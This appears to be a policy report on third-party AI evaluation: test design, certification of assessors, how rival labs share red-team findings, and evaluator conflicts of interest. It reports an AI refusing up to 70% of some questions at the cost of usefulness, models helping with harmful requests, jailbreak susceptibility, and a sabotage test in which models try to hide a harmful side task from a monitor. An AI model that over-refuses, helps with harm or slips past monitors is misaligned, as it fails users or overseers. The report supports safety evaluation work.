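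Evaluators first write down why they are running the test and exactly what they want to measure. They then look for suitable benchmarks, read some of the questions, and consider whether the questions are too easy or may already be in the model's training data. The network also recommends preregistration, which here means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. This makes it harder to change what the test is meant to measure after seeing the results.

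The next step is to settle the procedure. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts can differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

The network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy with each prompt is 50%. If the scores vary independently, the highest will typically be around 63% through luck alone. Different prompts' scores on the same questions are usually correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

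To avoid this, evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets. They explore the model's behaviour on perhaps two to five questions, tune their settings on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

These proportions can leave too few questions for the final set. With a 200-question benchmark, that set might have 50 questions and a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 7 points for all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions is usually what matters. Evaluators would do better to work out how many questions they need for a precise enough result, and tune on the rest.

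During the test, evaluators should start with small trial runs and keep complete logs for both the model and the grader. They should read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and compare their scores with the developer's. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model is serving a degraded version.

The guide recommends that evaluators validate an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample, though this method works less well for rare failures. It does not settle what a team with little money should do first. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute has suggested starting with the decision the test will inform and running light tests before expensive ones. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

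### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government wants to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people. The government had difficulty judging the quality of existing certificates, none of which came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government considered three ways to raise quality.

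| Model | What it vouches for | Main benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills | Helps clients recognise competent people and gives newcomers a career path | Needs good training and an agreed scope |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Makes services more consistent between firms | Methods are still changing, and firms combine them in different ways |
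| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Gives firms credibility in Britain and abroad | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to begin with people rather than methods because it worried that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that didn't exist and make firms slower to update their work. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under one well-known international scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accreditation was developing, but mainly for narrow purposes such as certifying how companies manage AI. *What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42006, a July 2025 standard on the competence of the bodies that do this certifying.

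Starting with people makes sense, because someone who understands sampling can apply that knowledge to next year's tests too. But an examiner needs to know what counts as good practice, so immature methods are also a problem for certifying professionals. The government partly accepts this. It thought that setting up a regulated professional body might be premature, and decided to work on ethics and skills first.

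The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June 2026 for an initial period of one year. It must produce a framework of skills and a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners. It must also set out what information different kinds of assessor need from their clients, recommend data standards and ways to make British qualifications work abroad, and propose a route to a formally recognised profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists these tasks. Certification would come later, probably starting with auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

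The consortium's core members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no organisation that specialises in testing the most capable models. Although it also has observers and an industry advisory group, it could easily produce a framework that suits auditors of a bank's lending software much better than people who look for deception in an unreleased model.

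Some members may also benefit from the outcome. BCS favours professional registration and could run a register itself. The Engineering Council reported survey results in which 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to be registered. BSI sells AI assessments and launched three new schemes in October, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Both organisations' experience is useful and their interests don't disqualify them, but neither should have the final say on its own role. Groves and colleagues found the same difficulty in their interviews, where many people thought their own organisation was the best one to certify the rest.

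### The case for and against certificates

The best argument for certification is that clients often can't tell a rigorous evaluation from a superficial one. A good certificate would help them choose, and would help new firms without well-known reports compete. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with higher levels and specialist endorsements above it. A certificate would mean more if it could be revoked. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be accountable, and two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought regulators could act against auditors who break professional rules.

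A client who can't judge an evaluator may be no better at judging a certificate. Experienced evaluators may not bother to get one, since their past work already shows their competence. If only newcomers apply, clients could see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. A certificate can also make its holder overconfident. For instance, someone with a general qualification might approve a medical system without understanding medicine.

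Certification could also entrench weak methods. For example, New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit that uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to the ideal ratio of 1 but be useless for finding good employees. Some interviewees thought that even an imperfect rule helps by making audits normal, while others feared that it turns them into a formality.

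An exam board for AI evaluators would have little agreed practice to draw on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on auditing whole AI systems and found that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification and that more than half didn't specify the auditor's role. Most of the audits described were only concepts or proposals, so the review probably understates what working auditors do.

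Certificates could also exclude people who do valuable work. An academic is unlikely to pay for a professional qualification to run one study, and tenants who know how a housing algorithm goes wrong may not want to become auditors. This would do more harm if developers could refuse access to anyone without a certificate. California will also require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

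A reasonable compromise is to require certificates only from people who sign formal audits on which a legal or commercial decision depends. Anyone else could test systems, report flaws and work on a certified auditor's team. For other evaluations, readers could rely on disclosure. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report their relevant expertise, experience, training and certificates, as well as how many people did the work and how much time they spent. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, though readers have to judge the information for themselves.

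The exam should test practical work. Candidates could receive an evaluation with several planted faults, such as leaked answers, an unreliable grader and a model that cheats, then find the faults and report which conclusions the results support. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) suggests that training include simulated failures, different courses for different roles and regular updates. Because training needs regular updates, certificates should also expire, perhaps after two or three years, and sooner for people who test agents.

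### Does training improve evaluations?

Some early evidence suggests that structured guidance can help evaluators find problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template. The researchers tried these on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. The process found problems specific to each system, and the experts' comments gave early evidence that it was useful.

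The trials provide little evidence about training, because the people who designed the materials also ran the trials. Nobody compared the designers with evaluators who lacked the materials, or checked whether a newcomer could learn to use them. ISACA reports good uptake of its courses, but this is also weak evidence, since a popular course can still teach the wrong things.

An exam with planted faults could measure whether a course helps people find faults. A training provider could randomly assign applicants to take the course now or later, then give both groups the same faulty evaluation to review before the second group starts the course. If half of the untrained group finds a particular fault and the course raises this to 70%, the trial would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for an evaluator to find among its own staff,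 but a large certification body could run such a trial. A government could reasonably be expected to wait for the results of one before making a course compulsory.

### Protecting testers from harmful material

Some testers spend their days getting models to produce racist abuse or other disturbing material, which they then have to read. Repeated exposure to such material has caused psychological harm to content moderators and crowd workers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues knew of few, if any, studies of red teaming itself, which confidentiality agreements often made hard to study.

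Red teaming may affect people differently from content moderation because testers write the prompts that produce the material. They might feel more in control, or more responsible for what they read. Some testers are permanent employees, while others are contractors, volunteers or crowd workers. Testers on short contracts may find it harder to refuse a task or get help afterwards.

Organisations can take precautions without waiting for better studies. They can tell testers what the work involves before they accept it, let them decline particular subjects without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on the worst material, and offer counselling to temporary workers as well as staff. Contracts should state that confidentiality doesn't stop testers from talking to a doctor or therapist about what they have seen.

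Automatic graders can spare people some of this reading, but someone still has to label answers to find out how often the grader is wrong. Evaluators can sometimes reuse those labels when they test another model, if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new model's answers. Labeling a small sample of the new answers can reveal large changes in that rate, and people would need to label another full set only if the sample showed such a change.

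## How can rival companies' red teams share techniques?

Red teams could spend less time rediscovering attacks if they knew which ones their rivals had already tried. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that red teamers from different organisations form a professional community. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google and many universities and institutes, and included Beth Barnes, who later founded METR.

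Few developers at the time had staff who were good at working out who might attack an AI system and how. A community of red teamers would publish good practice, study cases together, hold workshops and argue for policies that make red teaming more effective. Its members would see many systems, so they could recognise attacks that work on several of them and warn organisations outside the group. Companies could also share the cost of a joint team, which would give small companies better red teamers than they could afford alone.

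The proposal left open how broad such a group should be and how it should handle proprietary information. The two questions are related. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, would gain a lot from pooling what they know but compete fiercely and have a lot to protect. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggested the easier step of setting up shared outlets for lessons that aren't proprietary.

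### Findings, methods, tools and people

| What a company shares | Example | What the recipient gains | Main risk to the sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | A kind of jailbreak that works on a released model | It can check its own model for the same weakness | Bad publicity, or misuse before a fix |
| Methods | A way of searching for attacks that take many messages | It can find flaws that nobody has seen yet | A rival learns how the company builds or tests its models |
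| Tools | Software that runs attacks and grades the replies | It doesn't have to build its own | Attackers can use the software too |
| People | Joint workshops, or staff who change employer | It gets know-how that nobody has written down | The company loses secrets or staff |

Red-teaming methods are more useful to a rival than findings are, because a method can keep producing new findings after everyone has fixed the flaws already found, when those earlier findings have lost much of their value. Companies are therefore more reluctant to share their methods.

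People carry know-how between companies when they change jobs, without any agreement between the companies. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google DeepMind when he spoke at the October 2024 workshop, and was publishing safety research at Anthropic by August 2025. Regular contact between red teams at different companies is harder to arrange. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff at any company would be wise to get written permission before they discuss an attack technique with a competitor.

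### Who pays for the search?

Suppose finding a certain class of flaw costs 4, and the fix is worth 3 to each of five companies. No company will pay for the whole search, because it would lose 1. If the five split the cost evenly, each pays 0.8 for a fix worth 3, a net gain of 2.2.

This doesn't guarantee that the companies will cooperate. If four go ahead without the fifth, each of the four contributes 1 and gains 2 overall, while the fifth contributes nothing, still gets the fix, and gains 3. Every company would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out, so the search may never happen. The four could share the fix only with companies that contribute. That gives the fifth a reason to join, but if it still refuses, it goes without a fix that the others could have shared with almost no effort.

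Cooperation is easier to sustain in an ongoing arrangement than in a single exchange. Suppose each of five companies finds one class of flaw a year and shares it. Each spends 4 and gets 15 in value from the five findings, for a gain of 11. A company that stops searching but still receives the other four findings gains 12. The extra 1 is hardly worth the risk if the others would notice and stop sharing. But they may not notice, because a company can share its trivial findings and withhold the valuable ones.

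The example also assumes that a company doesn't mind its rivals getting safer. Suppose each rival's fix reduces the company's gain by *d* because it loses some competitive advantage. With four rivals, its gain from the even split drops from 2.2 to 2.2 − 4*d*, and disappears when *d* reaches 0.55. But *d* can be negative if a disaster at one company would bring new restrictions on all of them, because each then benefits when its rivals fix their models. A negative *d* is probably more common for biological weapons than for everyday wrong answers, since companies compete to have fewer wrong answers.

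Liability alone can keep a company from joining. A company that has received a report of a flaw can no longer say it didn't know about it, and if it expects the resulting legal costs to exceed 2.2, it is better off not joining.

Finally, a flaw in one company's model may not exist in the others. If each of the other four models has the flaw with probability *q*, the group gains on average when 3 + 12*q* is more than 4, or *q* is above about 8%. But the other four companies won't agree to an even split unless 3*q* is more than 0.8, or *q* is above about 27%. Between those two figures, they will agree only if the company that knows it has the flaw pays a larger share.

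### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main existing channel is a voluntary information-sharing agreement signed in March 2025 by all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It covers risks to national security and public safety, where rivals have most reason to help each other, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm.

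The agreement also limits what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company may use a rival's jailbreak to design a red-teaming exercise or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits should make companies more willing to share, although it seems hard to check that an engineer who learned something useful from a rival's report applied it only to safety.

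Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

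In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures and described no particular fix, so it's hard to tell how often companies share information. The Forum could publish the number of reports, the share that affected more than one company and the typical time to a fix without helping an attacker much. The agreement isn't public, and a forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum will enforce it. The commenter still thinks a private channel could be valuable, because a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing sensitive research with other developers when they would never approve publishing it.

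OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now using the same channel for a more commercial purpose, detecting "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports this from unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed its part. This work could help safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Free-riding is much less of a problem when each company has that much to lose, so cooperation on distillation is little evidence of whether the companies would share a jailbreak that costs them nothing commercially.

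### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. The arrangement let them share findings without formally handing over their methods, though each could probably learn something about the other's tests from the prompts that reached its servers.

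*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise, in which its researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the most labour-intensive part, a version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies. The researchers averaged scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests than the researchers expected when their instructions encouraged it. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most of the tests.

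OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make them invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

The exercise also showed that a test built for one company's models can mislead when another company uses it. Anthropic built its text-only harness for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In SHADE-Arena, an Anthropic test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how well each model worked with their set-up, which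 didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. A reader who saw only the scores could easily conclude that OpenAI's models were worse at sabotage.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Claude. In one test, it replayed conversations that its red teamers had written to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, as one would expect from attacks designed for another company's models. Red teamers who receive a rival's attack should therefore adapt it to their own model before deciding the model is safe. They also need to check the grader, because in one jailbreak scenario Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for grading errors.

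The companies probably learned a moderate amount from the exercise. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, though some of the scenarios were new to it, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said the exercise had exposed limitations in its own models and helped it improve its tools. The results covered only public models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the companies published them.

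OpenAI described the tests as mostly straightforward to run and wanted more standard software to make them easier. But Bowman and colleagues thought close coordination took a lot of organising and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They preferred releasing test materials openly, because any developer or outside evaluator can then use them.

Commercial rivalry also hindered the collaboration. On 1 August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI's technical staff using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and that its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. Dataconomy reports that the cutoff affected a different OpenAI team and that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI called it unrelated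 to the testing. Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped for more regular collaboration. Even so, a tester who relies on a competitor's ordinary terms of service can lose access over an unrelated dispute. A written exemption for safety testing, with a notice period, would give both sides more security.

### Open tools, sector exchanges and a joint statement

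Red teams can share techniques without negotiating if their companies release tools openly. Microsoft's PyRIT and the British government's Inspect are free to use, and Anthropic has released materials from its tests, including SHADE-Arena and the software behind its automated auditors. Free tools also help academics and small companies that the Forum's agreement excludes.

Once a test is public, developers can train on it and attackers can study it. Open release therefore works best for software that runs and records tests, and for scenarios that reveal a model's general tendencies. It works badly for a collection of attacks that still get dangerous biological information out of current models.

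Cybersecurity has had organised exchanges for much longer. Brundage and colleagues pointed in 2020 to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that security teams use to identify the threats they face. The non-profit MITRE maintains it. American companies also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which typically serve a single industry, and through similar organisations with broader membership. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that the Forum's channel complements these exchanges, and that governments should build on existing channels before creating new ones. He gave no example of an AI red-teaming technique that had passed through an ISAC. ISACs seem most useful for warning organisations such as hospitals and power companies, which run the systems that need protecting, about attacks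 that involve AI.

Companies can also coordinate a warning while keeping their methods secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they urged a faster move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. They said they were not publishing their methods, and did not mention sharing them with each other.

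The statement told other organisations what to do without telling attackers how to exploit the weaknesses. Red teams could do the same for a dangerous jailbreak by telling every developer which safeguard to strengthen and how urgently. But this approach is easier in cryptography because replacement standards already exist. A developer who hears only that "a long-conversation attack" works will probably need an example to fix the weakness.

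### What red teamers say about their work

A shared technique also has to make sense to the people who receive it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design or use datasets for red teaming language models. Some treated the work as open-ended exploration and others as a classification task, depending partly on their professional background. The practitioners wrote new prompts, adapted existing datasets or drew on people's conversations with models.

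These choices affect which harms testers can find with a dataset. Four widely used public datasets define harm differently. For example, HH-RLHF relies on human raters' preferences, AdvBench counts violations of a model's safety constraints, and HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories. Two companies could therefore each report that their models resisted 95% of attacks and mean different things. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who the user is and how the conversation develops, although some harms appear only over several messages or in other languages. A company that shares a dataset should explain what it counts as harm and which users and languages the dataset leaves out.

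*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including in-house staff, contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience in red teaming. Newcomers like these could benefit a lot from more experienced teams' written methods. The study found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that resistance and inertia within organisations made red teaming less effective. A company whose managers ignore their own red team is unlikely to act on a report from a rival's.

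Confidentiality makes this harder to study and to fix. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies have strong reasons to keep red-teaming results private, because disclosure could damage their reputations. Private sharing removes much of that risk but does not address internal resistance. Neither interview study tested whether exchanging techniques between companies improves red teaming, and the Chinese interviews may not describe practice at the American developers in the Forum.

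### Does antitrust law get in the way?

US antitrust law prohibits unreasonable restraints on trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as deals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by the Rule of Reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Companies can't use safety to justify restricting competition. Brundage and colleagues discussed this in 2020, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' society argued that price competition would make engineering work unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a defendant couldn't claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

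Antitrust law probably allows a company to tell its rivals about a jailbreak, because doing so doesn't restrict prices or output, and customers benefit from better safeguards. An agreement that nobody will release a new model until everyone has fixed the jailbreak is much riskier, because it limits what the companies sell. Sharing details of an unreleased model can also be risky, since they may reveal a competitor's research plans. Red teams can reduce this risk by sharing flaws in released models first and leaving out launch dates and training details. Brundage and colleagues recommended setting out exactly what participants may and may not share.

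Companies still want more certainty. In June 2026 Meserole asked for guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The request about distillation makes sense because large companies working together against cheaper competitors are closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent than companies exchanging jailbreaks.

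The Frontier Model Forum also worries that companies will share less if joining an exchange legally obliges them to report incidents to a regulator. It wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and other less serious events. That seems reasonable, as long as telling competitors about an incident never replaces a report the law already requires.

### Protecting dangerous details and trade secrets

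Dangerous details and trade secrets are both easier to protect if different recipients get different amounts of detail at different times. A workable arrangement could look like this:

| Material | First recipients | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| General lessons, such as a common fault in test environments | Everyone | Immediately |
| A category of attack on released models | Affected developers and approved evaluators | After a fix, or on a date agreed in advance |
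| Working attacks that reveal dangerous biological or hacking information | A few named security staff at affected developers | Possibly never; the public learns the category and whether it still works |
| A red team's own search methods | Members that contribute methods of their own | After some months, with details of training removed |

Delaying disclosure works quite well for trade secrets, because a method loses commercial value as competitors catch up. It works less well for dangerous information. If a jailbreak works on a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't force them to install a fix, and the attack may stay useful for years.

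A neutral host could reduce how much companies have to reveal to each other. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed that a trusted third party collect private incident reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove identifying details, while researchers look for patterns across the reports. With only six members, reports would be hard to keep anonymous. But a host with access to all the members' models could also run one company's attack against the others' models and tell each company only whether the attack worked and what kind it was, so the company that found the flaw could keep its method private.

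It isn't obvious who the host should be. The Forum already has the legal arrangements, but its members fund it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning another standards body, which they hope to launch in late 2026 or early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that members of the working group disagree about whether the body should test models itself. Smaller developers might reasonably doubt the neutrality of a body founded by their three largest competitors. A government institute would be more independent, but Meserole wants clearer rules on when information that companies volunteer to an agency could become public. Until those rules exist, companies will probably prefer a private host.

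### Would every team end up running the same tests?

Brundage and colleagues also warned that collaboration could make red teams too similar and give everyone a false sense of security. For example, if five teams use different methods and each has an independent 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all switch to a shared test that finds 70% of such flaws, each team does better on its own, but they all miss the same flaws, so the chance that nobody finds a given flaw rises to 30%.

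If the teams keep their own methods and share only their findings, all five companies learn about the flaw 97% of the time. They can also combine the two approaches by running the shared test alongside their own methods. If each team's own methods have a 30% chance of catching a flaw that the test missed, the probability that everyone misses a flaw is 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 5%. Real teams aren't fully independent, since they read the same papers and hire from the same places, so the benefit of variety would be smaller. It is still a good reason to share findings widely, treat shared tests as a minimum and give each team time to try its own ideas.

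### Are outside evaluators let in?

Third-party evaluators are mostly left out of this sharing. The Forum's mandate covers sharing with governments and civil society as well as companies, but it restricted the 2025 agreement to its members. In February 2026 it said it planned to extend sharing to companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers, and in May it was exploring what to share with governments. It hasn't announced a role for evaluators such as METR or SecureBio. They may benefit indirectly, because the agreement allows shared information to be used for research that enables independent evaluations.

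Outsiders had a small part in the 2025 exercise. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to arrange it. OpenAI thought independent evaluators, including the British and American government institutes, were particularly well placed to provide standard testing software.

In addition to software, evaluators could share what they learn about weaknesses in developers' systems. METR and Apollo have worked with several rival developers, so they may be the first to notice that two companies have the same weakness. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from telling either company about the other. A contract could instead let an evaluator report the category of a flaw to a shared channel without naming the developer or describing its systems. The channel's host could similarly pass on only the category of a flaw reported by researchers without contracts.

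Evaluators already handle unreleased models in confidence, which should ease any worries companies have about leaks. The channel could also give evaluators only the categories they are qualified to test, so a biology evaluator wouldn't receive a list of ways to steal passwords.

If developers could remove an evaluator from the channel after a critical report, the evaluator would have one more reason to soften its conclusions. The host should therefore use published rules to decide who joins, and remove an evaluator only for mishandling information.

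## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

An evaluator can favour a developer without lying. Every assessment involves dozens of small decisions, such as whether to spend another day on a strange transcript, or whether to call a risk "low" or "probably low". An evaluator who hopes the developer will invite them back may make most of these decisions in the developer's favour without noticing.

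### Bias without fraud

Payment is the most obvious source of bias. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds several others. An evaluator may come to rely on repeat contracts from one company. Its staff may still own shares in a former employer, because people who leave an AI company often can't sell them immediately. Some may later take a job at a company they assessed.

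A small evaluator that knows a client might pay billions to buy it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that client. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of the four assessors in its November pilot, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

Access can matter as much as money. A California legislator told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be cautious if they want access to a company again. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in a forum comment that many researchers, including Barnes, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies outside a small circle. Barnes blamed confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power.

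METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still has most of the other ties to them. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

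METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a sensible test for such ties. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

Even impartial evaluators can produce a biased result if the developer chooses among them. Suppose five evaluators would give different estimates of the same model's risk, with random errors that average zero. If the developer can tell which one will be the most lenient and hires that one, the published estimate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too low (if the errors are normally distributed). Choosing among the five by lottery would make the average error zero.

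### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Example | Who selects the evaluator | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Faculty at Anthropic | The developer | The developer, by ending the contract or not renewing it |
| Donors | METR | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | The developer can end access, and donors can stop giving |
| A common pool of companies' money | None yet for AI assessments | The fund | The fund, though a developer could still refuse access |
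| Government | The UK's AISI | The government, which may do the testing itself | The government, though a developer can leave a voluntary agreement |

Apollo Research prefers the first arrangement for now. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally charges clients the market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars people with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules deal well with anything resembling a bribe, but they can't remove the hope of another contract, which is a problem for any firm that depends on fees.

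Donor funding removes the fee but can bring in other interests. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individuals, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its published summary of this rule doesn't mention investors. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

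*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

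The comparison is a fair test of how the arrangement looks to outsiders. It is a weaker guide to how much any particular tie changes a report, because a donor who owns some shares has much less control over an evaluator than a client who can end its access at any time. METR has published harsh criticism of Anthropic, though nobody knows what it would have written with different donors. Evaluators could answer much of the objection by publishing each large donor's stake in AI companies and the share of the evaluator's income that donor provides, and by capping that share of income.

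Government money already supports some of this work. METR lists AISI among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. A public body doesn't depend on developers for business, but it does seem to answer to politicians, since officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, the company announced that Accenture would supply some. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys models, speak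 directly to staff and report incidents.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can do the same work for other developers.

Anthropic and Accenture also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture sells services built on Claude, and the two companies have launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation deal addressed the potential conflict of interest.

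On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. One of its minimum conditions, which Accenture appears not to meet, is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

The evaluation fees are probably the smaller part of the problem. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal instalments, it would add only about 0.3% to that revenue each year. A small non-profit that lost its main client would suffer far more. But Accenture's consultants also persuade companies to adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was dangerous would make those sales harder. Accenture therefore has reason to protect Claude's reputation even if Anthropic never pressures it.

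Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This could make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, or give it an interest in how the two companies' safety records compare.

The usual remedy is to separate the evaluators' pay, promotion and management from the part of the firm that sells. That separation would be incomplete at the top of Accenture, because Marc Warner is both Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer. US accounting law goes further and restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI that covered joint products would probably make Accenture choose between evaluating Claude and selling it.

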